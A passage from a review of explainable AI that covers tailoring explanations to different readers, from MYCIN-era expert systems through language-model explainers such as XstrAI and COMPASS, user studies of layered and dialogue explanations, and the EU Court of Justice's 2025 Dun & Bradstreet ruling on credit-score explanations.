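MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, recommended drugs for infections and explained its advice by showing the rules it had used. One rule was to combine two drugs against a particular bacterium, but it did not include the reason, which is that the drugs strengthen each other. Specialists already knew this, but a student could read the rule and still not understand the advice.

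Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a paper from 1982, described a prototype that could explain the same medical facts in more or less detail. The program stores chains of causes. Its builders give every concept in a chain a score for complexity and another for importance. The program then works as follows:

1. The user states their expertise, *E*, on a scale from 1 to 10.
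2. The program sets a detail level, *D*, at *E* + 2. It adds another 2 whenever the user asks for more detail.
3. It mentions every concept with a complexity between *E* and *D*, including *E* and *D* themselves. It treats simpler concepts as obvious and more complex ones as too detailed.
4. It always mentions the concepts at the two ends of the chain.
5. It also mentions any concept with an importance of at least *E* + 2, whatever its complexity.
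6. Where it skips a concept, it links the concepts on either side with one broader statement.

Wallis and Shortliffe's main example is how overactive parathyroid glands, which help control calcium in the body, can cause kidney stones.

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 |
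| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 |

A user with an expertise of 3 sees concepts with a complexity from 3 to 5, plus the first and last concepts in the causal chain. This user is told that the overactive glands raise calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises to 7, which adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. The explanation then says that the glands cause bone breakdown, which raises calcium in the blood. This raises calcium in the urine, which causes the stones.

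The user then raises their stated expertise to 7 and asks how the glands lead to bone breakdown. The range is now 7 to 9, so the program mentions cyclic AMP and osteoclasts, which it had left out of both earlier answers.

When a user with an expertise of 6 asks the original question, the program would normally skip high calcium in the blood as obvious, because its complexity is only 3. The importance rule keeps it in because its importance is 8, exactly two points above the user's expertise. For a user with an expertise of 7, the program would leave it out and rely on the user to supply it.

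The shortest answer is sound but incomplete, because it states nothing false but leaves out five of the eight concepts. If calcium in the blood raises calcium in the urine, and calcium in the urine causes stones, then calcium in the blood causes stones. A beginner who wants the general idea loses little from the omissions, so the answer is a counterexample to the fourth premise of the dilemma.

The sample explanations, however, use "caused by" for every link, even though the program stores a certainty for each one. The link from calcium in the urine to calcium-based stones has a certainty of only 0.5, where 1 means certain, so a beginner might think that high calcium always leads to stones. Skipping steps can also mislead when two causes work against each other. Wallis and Shortliffe note that their simplified chain omits the fact that parathyroid hormone makes the kidneys retain calcium,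 which would lower calcium in the urine. In a fuller network, a summary that followed only one of the two routes could get the overall effect wrong.

The program also relies on a system that reasons in steps. The second lender's forest adds up the votes of a hundred trees, so it has no chain of reasoning to shorten. Leaving out a feature would hide some of the reasons for the forest's result, whereas leaving out osteoclasts hides only a stage between two reasons that the reader can still see.

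A single number also describes a reader crudely, since a doctor may know a lot about kidneys and little about hormones. Wallis and Shortliffe suggest keeping a separate score for each area and correcting it when a user asks about something the program had assumed they knew. They illustrate their prototype with sample dialogues but report no test of whether readers learned more from it.

### A separate argument for the reader

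Wallis and Shortliffe's program explains its conclusions with the same network of causes that it reasons with. In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1989) proposed separating explanation from reasoning. They argued that a record of a program's steps suits the engineers who maintain it much better than the people who use it. A good explanation for users may have to reorganise the reasoning and add information that the program never used.

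*Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992) describes a prototype called Rex. As Lacave and Díez summarise it, the expert system first solves the problem and produces clues about its reasoning. A filter selects some of the clues. A second module, with its own knowledge of the subject, looks for concepts that justify them, and a third turns the result into sentences.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the first process the line of reasoning and the second the line of explanation. If the reasoning is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute an approach that is easier to understand. Wick compares this with human experts, who often cannot remember every step they took and fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as material from textbooks.

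*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) applied the idea to plans for cutting metal parts. One rule in the system limits the speed for rough cuts in cast iron, and an attached note explains that the tool would otherwise wear badly. The planner can apply the rule without the note, but a machinist who wonders why the plan is so slow needs the note. Because the explainer does not depend on the planner's steps, it can also look for reasons to support a plan that a person drew up. Kühn and Birk see this as an independent check on the solution.

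The main objection is that such an explanation may not describe what the system did. Moore and Paris put fidelity first on their list of requirements, holding that an explainer must draw on the same knowledge that the system used to solve the problem. Otherwise, it could produce a good argument for a conclusion that the system reached for a bad reason. Kühn and Birk also ask whether a reconstructive explanation deceives the user, and they accept that an engineer checking that the system works correctly needs a record of its actual steps.

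Reconstructive explainers also have a practical drawback. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues point out in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that such an explainer has to repeat much of the expert system's work. In their design, the expert system fills in a second description of the problem while it reasons. A communication specialist designs this description for human readers, so it can leave out details that only the computer needs, but its contents come from the reasoning itself.

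Whether reconstruction is acceptable depends on the question. The machinist wants to know if the plan is good, and an argument from engineering knowledge can answer that. A refused borrower who asks why the lender turned her down wants to know what the lender did, so a sensible reason for refusing her would not answer her question if the forest never used it.

### What the reader wants to do

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) identifies six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. Creators build or own the system, and operators use it directly. Executors make decisions based on its output, and decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect. Data-subjects are the people whose records helped train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles. For example, a driver who plans a route on a phone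 is the operator, the executor and the decision-subject.

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish explanations, which give reasons for an output, from transparency, which provides information about a system's workings and training data. They think creators and examiners need both. People whose data trained the system mainly need transparency, because they may never see any of its outputs.

These roles suggest what people want to do, but two people with the same role may want different things. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes people's aims separately from their jobs and knowledge. Four of these aims would need quite different explanations of the second lender's forest.

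Someone debugging the forest needs to find where it goes wrong and which data or trees cause the errors. Engineers usually do this, but Suresh and colleagues argue that people close to a problem are often better at noticing errors. A loan officer might know that a local employer reports wages late, and that the forest treats the delay as a loss of income.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction needs to know how reliable it is and when the system tends to fail. A list of reasons for the prediction may not tell them this and could do harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which explaining every recommendation made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even the wrong ones.

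Someone contesting a decision needs evidence that it was mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary. The most useful evidence may be about other people. For example, an applicant who suspects age discrimination would want to know how the forest treats older applicants with the same payment record.

An auditor may need explanations of decisions the system made months ago. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the lender must then have stored the explanations or be able to regenerate them. To test whether different applicant details would have changed a decision, the auditor needs the system to respond as it would have at the time. This can be expensive if the model keeps changing.

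### Three frameworks applied to one refusal

Suppose the forest rejects a loan application from a 25-year-old with one late payment, and both she and the loan officer want an explanation. Tomsett and colleagues and Suresh and colleagues provide two ways to decide what explanation each should get. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) provides a third. It presents an IBM toolkit of eight explanation methods, with a short decision tree for choosing between them, and uses a bank as an example.

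| Framework | For the applicant | For the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | Reasons that help her change or challenge the decision | The details of the application that mattered most |
| Arya and colleagues | A few factors she could change | Similar past applicants with the same result |
| Suresh and colleagues | Depends on whether she wants to reapply or contest the decision | Depends on whether the officer is judging the prediction or justifying it to the applicant |

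Arya and colleagues suggest giving a bank executive a surrogate model of the whole system, since the executive cares about the system's general behaviour rather than any one applicant.

The advice for the applicant differs most if she thinks her age counted against her. A list of factors she could change would leave out age. In Suresh and colleagues' framework, contesting the decision is a separate aim that requires a way to detect discrimination. The lender could avoid this omission by asking what she wants to do before it chooses an explanation method.

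Suresh and colleagues also object to placing people on a line from novice to expert. They instead distinguish formal knowledge, practical skill and personal experience, each of which can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. The applicant may know nothing about forests but a great deal about how lenders have treated her neighbourhood. Suresh and colleagues would consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it ignored this history, including redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in particular areas.

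Tomsett and colleagues pay more attention to conflicts of interest. A lender may worry that applicants who understand the system well will learn to game it. It may also refuse to show an applicant similar cases, because they would reveal other people's personal data. If only the loan officer sees those cases, the officer has evidence about the decision that the applicant cannot check.

All three frameworks are proposals for organising the problem. Suresh and colleagues applied theirs to 58 papers and found that it could describe the people and aims in them. This does not show that explanations chosen with its help work better.

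### Time and stakes

The same decision can require different explanations at different times. In one of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios, a military commander has to decide whether to attack a person whom a system has identified as a target, and a tribunal may examine the order afterwards. The stakes are equally high for both, but the commander may have only minutes, while the tribunal can presumably take weeks. High stakes are a reason to provide a fuller explanation only if the reader has time to read it.

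Professionals with limited time don't necessarily want the shortest explanation. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), six of eight people who score sleep recordings preferred a medium level of detail, two preferred a high level and none preferred a low one. In another study, of a system for managing a speech impairment, patients preferred the less detailed of two explanations and clinicians preferred the more detailed one. Neither result shows which explanation led to better decisions.

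### Explanations that open further

A lender that knows little about its readers can show a short explanation first and let them open longer ones, a design called progressive disclosure. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) traces the idea to early word processors and the Xerox Star, an office computer, and suggests applying it to risk scores. A reader would see the score with a sentence of explanation and could then ask for more. This resembles ordinary conversation, in which people explain things when the situation calls for it.

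Barzilay and colleagues built an early explainer of this kind for a program that recommended computer security measures. The user saw one sentence recommending a measure for a particular site, and could click on two questions about what damage the measure would prevent and what it would protect. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) describes a credit-approval system whose explainer lets readers click on marked words for further explanations. The explainer draws these from more than 50 web pages and puts the simplest and most relevant first. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a planned three-layer explanation for a system that classifies reviews: a summary in plain language, the parts of the text that influenced the result, and a ranking of features.

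The layers have to be consistent with each other. *Incremental XAI* (2024) proposes making each simple explanation lead into a more detailed one, because people learn by adding to what they already know. The second lender could begin with "Your late payment and high balance counted most, but other factors also mattered." The next layer could list every feature with its score, including age, and the last could contain the trees. If the lender began instead with a surrogate tree that ignored age, the second layer would contradict the first.

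Some evidence supports starting with a simpler explanation. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, cites one study in which people benefited from seeing simplified feedback first, and another suggesting that people understand a system more accurately when a general explanation comes before detailed ones. In a third study, of 199 people, participants understood a university admissions algorithm better with an interactive display than with a static one. The survey contrasts this result with a later study of two other tasks, so interaction may not always help.

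The main weakness is that many people never open the second layer. Wallis and Shortliffe mention that MYCIN's users could get a summary of its reasoning by adding a number to their question, but seldom did. Newcomers may be especially likely to stop early, since the same survey reports that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts do but are more prone to be satisfied with them without good reason. The first layer therefore has to be safe to read alone, so it should be true and mention any important omission.

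### Matching explanations to personality

Researchers have tested whether adapting explanations to readers' personalities helps. Much of this work concerns need for cognition, or how much a person seeks out and enjoys mental effort. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) studied a program that teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint problems, in which every value has to satisfy a set of rules. The program gave hints and could explain why it gave them. Students with a low need for cognition paid less attention to the explanations. Students with low conscientiousness learned more with explanations, but more conscientious students did not.

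This suggests that students who are low on both traits tend to ignore explanations that would help them. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, recruited 39 such students for a follow-up study with the same program. Each hint had up to six pages of explanation, three on why the program gave the hint and three on how it determined this.

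In the control group, students had to click a button to see the first page of the explanation. In the other group, the first page opened along with the hint, and a message encouraged students to keep reading if they tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds. The content was the same for everyone. Three students in the second group received no hints, which left 20 in that group, compared with 16 in the control group.

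| | First page on request | First page opens automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Students who went beyond the first page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Average time spent looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average learning gain | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The learning gain is

(score after − score before) / (largest possible difference),

so a gain of 0.7 means that students achieved 70% of the possible improvement.

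That is a remarkably large effect for a change that added no new content, and the groups were small, so the study needs repeating. Students who looked at the explanations for longer also tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.5. But the two control students who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little. They may have spent so long reading because they were confused.

The automatic first page seems to have mattered more than the message. Seven of the 10 students who saw the message dismissed it, though four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on earlier explanations, so they probably had good reason to move on. Students also spent less time on the first page as it kept reappearing. They looked at it for between 5 and 40 seconds the first few times, but for 5 seconds or less by the fourth. Bahel and colleagues suggest switching back to explanations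 on request once a student's attention declines.

Every student in the study was low on both traits, so it does not show that explanations work better when they match a reader's personality. The automatic page might have helped other students just as much. The study is better evidence about layered explanations. Of the nine control students who never opened an explanation, three had not noticed the button and four saw no need for an explanation. A designer could address both problems without testing anyone's personality.

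Results from other subjects are mixed. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan requests. Most participants had help from an AI system, with either no explanation or one of four kinds. Need for cognition made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how much mental effort the task took. People with high and low need for cognition also ranked the parts of the display in the same order of importance, with the applicant's details first, then the explanation, then the AI's prediction and confidence.

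Cau and Spano also describe two earlier studies of a music recommender by the same team. In the first, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. The second found no such effect. People had to open the explanations in the first study, whereas the second always displayed them. Together with the tutoring results, this suggests that need for cognition mainly affects whether people look at an explanation, and has less effect on what they get from it.

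A tailored explanation also has to work better than a good standard one. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) tests an adaptive method that weighs each person's preferences against how well they perform with each format. It compares this method with four alternatives, including one that gives everyone explanations in ordinary language, because an earlier stage of the research had found that this format produced the best performance and suited most people's preferences. When one format is best for most people, personalisation can help only the minority it doesn't suit, and it may choose the wrong format for some of the majority.

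Tailoring explanations to readers' knowledge of the subject seems more promising than tailoring them to personality, because knowledge affects which words and steps readers can follow. Bahel and colleagues cite an experiment with a decision game in which explanations helped only the less skilled players. In healthcare, researchers have studied knowledge of the subject more than any other personal characteristic. But *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found that only five of the 25 papers whose participants had different levels of knowledge and experience analysed the effect of those differences.

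## Explanations rewritten for each audience by language models

Wallis and Shortliffe's 1982 program could adjust its detail only because its builders had scored every concept by hand. A language model can write for a new audience without that work, so a hospital or a lender could cheaply give each reader a separate version of the same explanation. Most such systems work in three stages. First, an explanation method either scores the features behind a prediction, as SHAP does, or finds a counterfactual. A language model then turns the result into prose for a named audience, such as patients. Finally, a checker compares the prose with the scores or the counterfactual and sends it back to the language model if they don't match.

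Explingo (Zytek et al., 2024) is an early example, though it does not tailor its explanations to a particular audience. One language model writes a short explanation, guided by three samples, and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. If the average grade is too low, the first model tries again. *PONTE* (2026) describes a system with two checkers. One makes sure that the numbers are right and that the text mentions every feature the counterfactual changes. The other compares the style with a profile of the reader, which the system updates from the reader's comments.

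### One prediction for three readers

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, present XstrAI, a system that writes for patients, clinicians and data scientists. They trained random forests to predict diabetes and stroke, and scored each prediction with SHAP. For every case, XstrAI makes a fixed record of the patient's details, the prediction, the scores and the kinds of claim the text must avoid. All three versions start from this record. Three language-model agents then produce each version:

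1. The Framer plans the text, including its tone, its cautions and the order of the features.
2. The Narrator writes the text from the record and the plan.
3. The Reviewer gives it a score from 1 to 5, and either accepts it or asks for changes. It checks that the text matches the record, preserves the direction and relative size of each SHAP score, avoids claims about causes or diagnoses, gives no medical advice and suits the reader.

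A text can go through two revisions at most.

As an invented example, suppose the model gives a 71-year-old woman a 76% chance of a stroke, compared with an average of 50%. Her age adds 19 percentage points, her blood sugar 7 and her body mass index (BMI) 5. Not having high blood pressure takes off 3 points, and her other details take off 2. The three versions might read:

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
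| Patient | The model placed you in its higher-risk group for stroke. Your weight and age raised the estimate, and so did your blood sugar. Not having high blood pressure lowered it. This is not a diagnosis. |
| Clinician | The model estimates a 76% probability of stroke. Age (71) contributed most, followed by average glucose (190 mg/dL) and BMI (31). The absence of hypertension lowered the estimate. These contributions describe the model and do not establish causes. |
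| Data scientist | P(stroke) = 0.76, against a baseline of 0.50. SHAP values: age +0.19, average glucose +0.07, BMI +0.05, hypertension (absent) −0.03, other features −0.02. |

The patient's version leaves out the numbers and mentions weight first, because she may be able to change it. XstrAI's texts for patients also left out the values of features, and they placed features that a patient could change an average of 0.6 places higher than in the original order. The other two versions kept that order almost exactly.

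In one real stroke case, the Reviewer gave a score of 2 to a draft for a patient that listed all the main features as reasons for a positive prediction, although hypertension and gender had pushed the prediction the other way. With the same mistake in the invented case, the woman would read that her normal blood pressure was a cause for concern.

### Mistakes in the prose and mistakes in the scores

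He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, measured how often a language model misreports SHAP scores. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 100 short texts, each about the four most important features in a random forest's prediction. They did this four times and kept the worst set, to leave more room for improvement. In that set, about 30 of the 100 texts contained at least one mistake. The texts gave the wrong direction for about 4% of the features and the wrong rank for about 10%.

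Some of these mistakes made the explanation more plausible. In one case, SHAP showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing an exam, but the language model wrote that it had lowered the chance. Readers may need to know about an odd effect like this, since it could be a sign that the predictive model is faulty.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked and revised the texts, the number with mistakes fell from 30 to 3. But when He and Martens added an agent to make the writing flow better, 25 or 28 texts still had mistakes, depending on the set-up. This agent sometimes suggested grouping similar features, or reversing an effect to fit common sense.

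The fall to 3 may overstate the improvement. The checker uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and a simple program compares them with the scores. The same checker guided the revisions and counted the remaining mistakes, so any mistake it tends to miss would remain uncounted in the text. It also erred in the other direction, reporting mistakes in texts that were arguably correct.

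A text that passes this check matches the scores, but the scores may misdescribe the system. He and Martens assume that the scores are accurate, but Sullivan notes that researchers have made SHAP hide the feature that mattered most. If the second lender's SHAP scores hid the effect of age, a letter that reported them perfectly would pass the check without telling the applicant that her age counted against her.

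Choosing a better explanation method for each case may reduce this second kind of error. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs SHAP, LIME and Anchors on every case and selects one according to preset measures. A language model then uses passages from relevant articles to help write up the result for a machine-learning engineer, a subject specialist or a non-technical user.

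One measure, infidelity, compares how the scores predict the model's output will change when the input changes with how it actually changes. A lower value means a more faithful explanation. LIME averaged 0.30 on heart-disease data and 0.08 on thyroid-cancer data, while SHAP averaged 0.36 and 0.23. SHAP still received the highest satisfaction ratings. The ratings came from a language model playing the users, so they are hardly evidence of what people would think, but they show that a judge can prefer the less faithful method.

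An explanation can describe accurate SHAP scores correctly and still mislead a reader about the world. Musicco and colleagues trained their stroke model on equal numbers of people who had and had not had a stroke, although only about 5% of people in the original data had had one. If the model's estimates were right for the balanced sample, an estimate of 76% would correspond to a risk of about 14% in the original group. A clinician who read "76%" as the patient's actual risk would greatly overestimate it, and comparing the text with the SHAP scores would not reveal the problem.

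### Whether lay readers get less faithful versions

Musicco and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to directly compare the faithfulness of versions for lay readers with that of versions for experts. They used a language model to extract each feature's direction and rank from the texts, then compared these with the SHAP scores. They also tested a simpler method, in which a single prompt told one of two language models who the reader was.

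| Version | Direction preserved | Rank preserved |
|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, patient | 70% | 79% |
| XstrAI, clinician | 100% | 99% |
| XstrAI, data scientist | 100% | 99% |
| Single prompt, patient | 99% | 89% or 96% |
| Single prompt, clinician | 100% | 97% or 100% |
| Single prompt, data scientist | 100% | 99% or 100% |

XstrAI's versions for patients clearly preserved less of the evidence. They scored zero for reporting features' values correctly because they left the values out. The 30% of directions scored as failures may also include omissions, so they were not necessarily all false. The score for rank was lower partly because XstrAI deliberately moves changeable features up.

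The single prompt preserved 99% of the directions for patients, so explanations can be written for laypeople without losing them. XstrAI probably loses directions because of the way it simplifies. A patient who reads that blood pressure "played a part" has read nothing false, but she cannot tell whether it raised or lowered her estimate. Researchers would have to count false statements and omissions separately to find out how much lay readers are misled.

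Tailoring can also make a text less accurate when its readers are specialists. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, tried to tailor a language model's explanations of general topics, such as DNA, to 11 groups, including philosophers and game developers. They did this by adjusting the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They extracted typical features of each group's style and knowledge, such as the use of code snippets, from its answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

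They then gave the model a statement of each feature, such as "You include code snippets", and its negation, and recorded the difference in activations. A weighted sum of these differences gives the group's steering vector *s*. While the model writes, the program replaces its activations *a* with

*a* + λ*s*,

where λ controls the strength of the steering. With one small model, steering and a more detailed prompt raised a score for how well the text fitted the group from 0.13 to 0.44, compared with simply naming the group in the prompt. But the score for factual accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.23.

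Nine biologists, philosophers and game developers also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. They found the steered texts better tailored than those from the simple prompt (4.2 against 3.1), but less plausible (3.9 against 4.6) and, on average, slightly less helpful (3.6 against 4.0). An earlier steering method produced an explanation of DNA for game developers that was almost entirely code, which looked familiar but taught them little about DNA.

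### Recognising the intended reader

Musicco and colleagues asked three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, to match XstrAI's texts to their audiences. All three were correct in all 208 cases. People did much worse on a similar task in *Mind the Prompt*, a study by Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026). Their system, COMPASS, explains plans that divide work between robots and people on a building site or a farm. It writes for AI experts, specialists in finance or administration, and non-experts.

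| | XstrAI | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three language models | Five people with a computer science background |
| Texts to match | All three versions of a case together | One explanation at a time |
| "Unsure" allowed | No | Yes |
| Correct matches | 100% | 49.8% (building site), 62.4% (farm) |
| Correct by guessing | 33% | 33% |

The gap does not show that language models are better judges than people, because their tasks were so different. A judge who sees three versions side by side can match the one full of SHAP values to the data scientist and the one without numbers to the patient, which leaves the third for the clinician. A person who sees only one explanation has to judge it without comparing it to the others.

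The COMPASS texts were also harder to tell apart. Vázquez and colleagues combined every audience with every choice of tone, detail and format, so some explanations for non-experts were long and formal, and some for AI experts were short and casual. Technical terms such as "Pareto optimality" may have made many of the explanations seem meant for AI experts. The judges recognised only 37% of the explanations for non-experts in the building site case and 23% in the farm case. Vázquez and colleagues add that none of the judges worked in finance, which may have made that audience harder to identify.

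Even an instruction about length did not always have a visible effect. In a separate survey about the building site, 12 of the 19 people shown an explanation meant to be detailed described it as a summary.

XstrAI's perfect score also depends on which test is used. Musicco and colleagues compared each sentence in XstrAI's texts with sentences from medical papers, machine-learning papers and health information for the public. They found that 89% of the stroke texts and 83% of the diabetes texts resembled writing for their intended audience, but only 56% of the diabetes texts for data scientists did.

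It is much easier to recognise who a text is for than to understand it. Readers can tell that a text is written for patients from its short words, reassuring tone and lack of numbers, even if it gets the effect of blood pressure backwards. The faulty stroke draft that XstrAI's Reviewer rejected would probably have passed a matching test. The final versions for patients were not especially simple either. They scored at about the level of the last year of American high school on a standard readability formula.

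COMPASS has a related weakness, because it learns from whether people accept its explanations. It estimates the chance that a group will accept a given tone, level of detail or format as

(acceptances + 1) / (acceptances + rejections + 2).

In a demonstration, the number of times AI experts accepted explanations written as paragraphs rose from 29 to 34, while rejections rose from 8 to 57. The estimated acceptance rate fell from 77% to 38%, and COMPASS switched to step-by-step lists. Tracking acceptances and rejections is a sensible way to learn what people like, but it does not show whether they understood the explanation.

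### What members of each audience understood

Few studies have tested whether the intended readers understand these texts. Musicco and colleagues asked five doctors, five data scientists and five laypeople to rate six texts each. On average, the laypeople rated their own understanding of the factors behind the prediction 4.2 out of 5, usefulness 3.5 and trust 3.0. The doctors' averages were 4.7, 4.3 and 4.1. The survey did not test participants' understanding, and nobody rated another version for comparison.

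*ContextualSHAP* (2025) compares SHAP charts alone, charts with general text and charts with text tailored to the context. Laypeople rated the explanations easier to understand with general text, and easier still with contextual text. Doctors gained little from contextual text over general text and preferred short explanations. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), industrial specialists likewise skipped the detailed breakdowns to find the recommendation. They also found raw SHAP values unhelpful, so the researchers removed them. Subject experts may therefore want less detail about the model than data scientists do.

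*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports a user test of a tool that explains the internal workings of language models. People with little experience of such models answered 95% of the questions correctly, and experienced users answered all of them correctly. But all 18 participants were computer science students, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

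Martens and colleagues' comparison of stories with SHAP charts is still some of the best evidence that prose helps laypeople, but it does not show that a version for a particular audience works better than a good general one. Researchers could test this by giving patients and clinicians each other's versions as well as their own, and asking everyone the same questions about the model. No published study appears to have done this.

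### Explanations through dialogue

Letting readers ask questions removes the need to guess in advance what they want to know. TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in 2023, lets people ask about a model in ordinary language. It translates each question into an analysis of the model, runs it and reports the result. According to Corrales and colleagues, most of the clinicians and machine-learning professionals who tried it preferred it to a conventional dashboard.

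However, people can ask good questions only if they notice what an explanation has left out. In the stroke example, the patient's version mentions her weight first because she can change it. She may conclude that losing weight would lower the estimate, but a SHAP score does not establish this. It describes only what her current weight contributes to the estimate.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports this kind of mistake in interviews with nine people without training in machine learning, who were asked about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Four used the scores for an applicant's features to decide which way the features should change. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones.

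The researchers then let participants ask a chat system questions, and it answered each with a suitable explanation. Many of the mistakes persisted because the system never explained why the original explanation could not answer their question. One participant who had read about the features' importance still believed that a counterfactual showed it too.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a system that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If it cannot, the system gives the reason and then provides an explanation that can. They tested it on 316 people, most of whom reported little familiarity with AI. Each person saw either feature scores or curves showing how the result would change if one feature varied. Some had no chat system, some had one that only pointed out what the explanation could not show, and the rest had the full system.

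People with a chat system had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat system. The right answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help available beforehand | "Cannot tell" questions right, with feature scores | "Cannot tell" questions right, with curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
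| Chat that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chat that also gives another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full system also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. With feature scores, their accuracy on those questions was 80.4%, against 67.6% for people without a chat system.

Part of the improvement may come from time and practice. People with the full system spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without a chat system, and they took the test straight afterwards. The large study did not test an ordinary chat system that only finds a suitable explanation, so the evidence that such a system fails to correct mistakes comes from the nine interviews.

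Other results for dialogue are less encouraging. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment that compared a chat assistant with a fixed set of questions and answers. Participants scored only 47–50% on understanding the model and 32–34% on identifying its errors. *Watching AI Think* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which explanations in dialogue increased people's understanding and trust, but also made them rely too much on the AI's recommendations.

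## Explanations owed to individuals and experts who check on their behalf

A borrower or a patient usually gets whatever explanation the lender or hospital chooses to give. Sometimes the law requires one, and courts then have to decide how simple and faithful it must be and who can check it. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on these questions for credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

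### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The phone company relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people subject to important automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information.

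Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told CK. It had given her a score and explained that certain social and demographic data about her counted equally towards it. In October 2019, a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act because it thought the company had already met its obligation. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court of Vienna.

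More seriously, the Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The explanation about equal weights was easy to follow, but it seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert asked for five things:

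- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's

With the first four items, someone could recalculate CK's score. The list of other people's scores would help to expose a company that supplied a formula that gives the right score for CK but that it uses for nobody else. But the list could also reveal those people's personal data, so the Vienna court asked whether an authority or court could examine it on CK's behalf.

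### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case. It held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used that data.

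Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is complicated. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court also addressed the mismatch between CK's score and the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet did not show CK the assessment it made for the phone company, she has a right to see it, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why it differed from the one it gave her.

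A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

The judgment therefore requires an explanation to be simple and sound, but it need not be complete. The Court considered whether CK could demand an "exhaustive explanation" and answered that the company must explain its procedure "by means of relevant information". This duty is much easier to meet than the one Rao has in mind when arguing that regulators may be asking for the impossible.

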